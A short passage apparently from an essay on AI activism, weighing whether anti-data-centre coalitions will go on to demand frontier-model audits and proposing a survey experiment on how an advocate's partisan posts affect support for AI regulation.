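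Leicht and the organisers disagree about what a coalition will do once it forms. People who defeat a data centre could go on to demand audits of frontier models, or they could stop campaigning. So far the votes have been about data centres, and the laws on frontier AI in California and New York owed more to legislators and experts than to street protests. That favours Leicht's view for now, but the movement is young and organisers have had little chance to persuade data-centre campaigners to make wider demands.

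Researchers could test the rule about a second cause without waiting for an election. They could show Democrats and Republicans the same warning about AI from the same advocate, but have some of them read the advocate's posts on immigration or abortion first. Comparing the groups' support for AI regulation would show how much the posts reduce it, and a second survey some months later would show whether the effect lasts.
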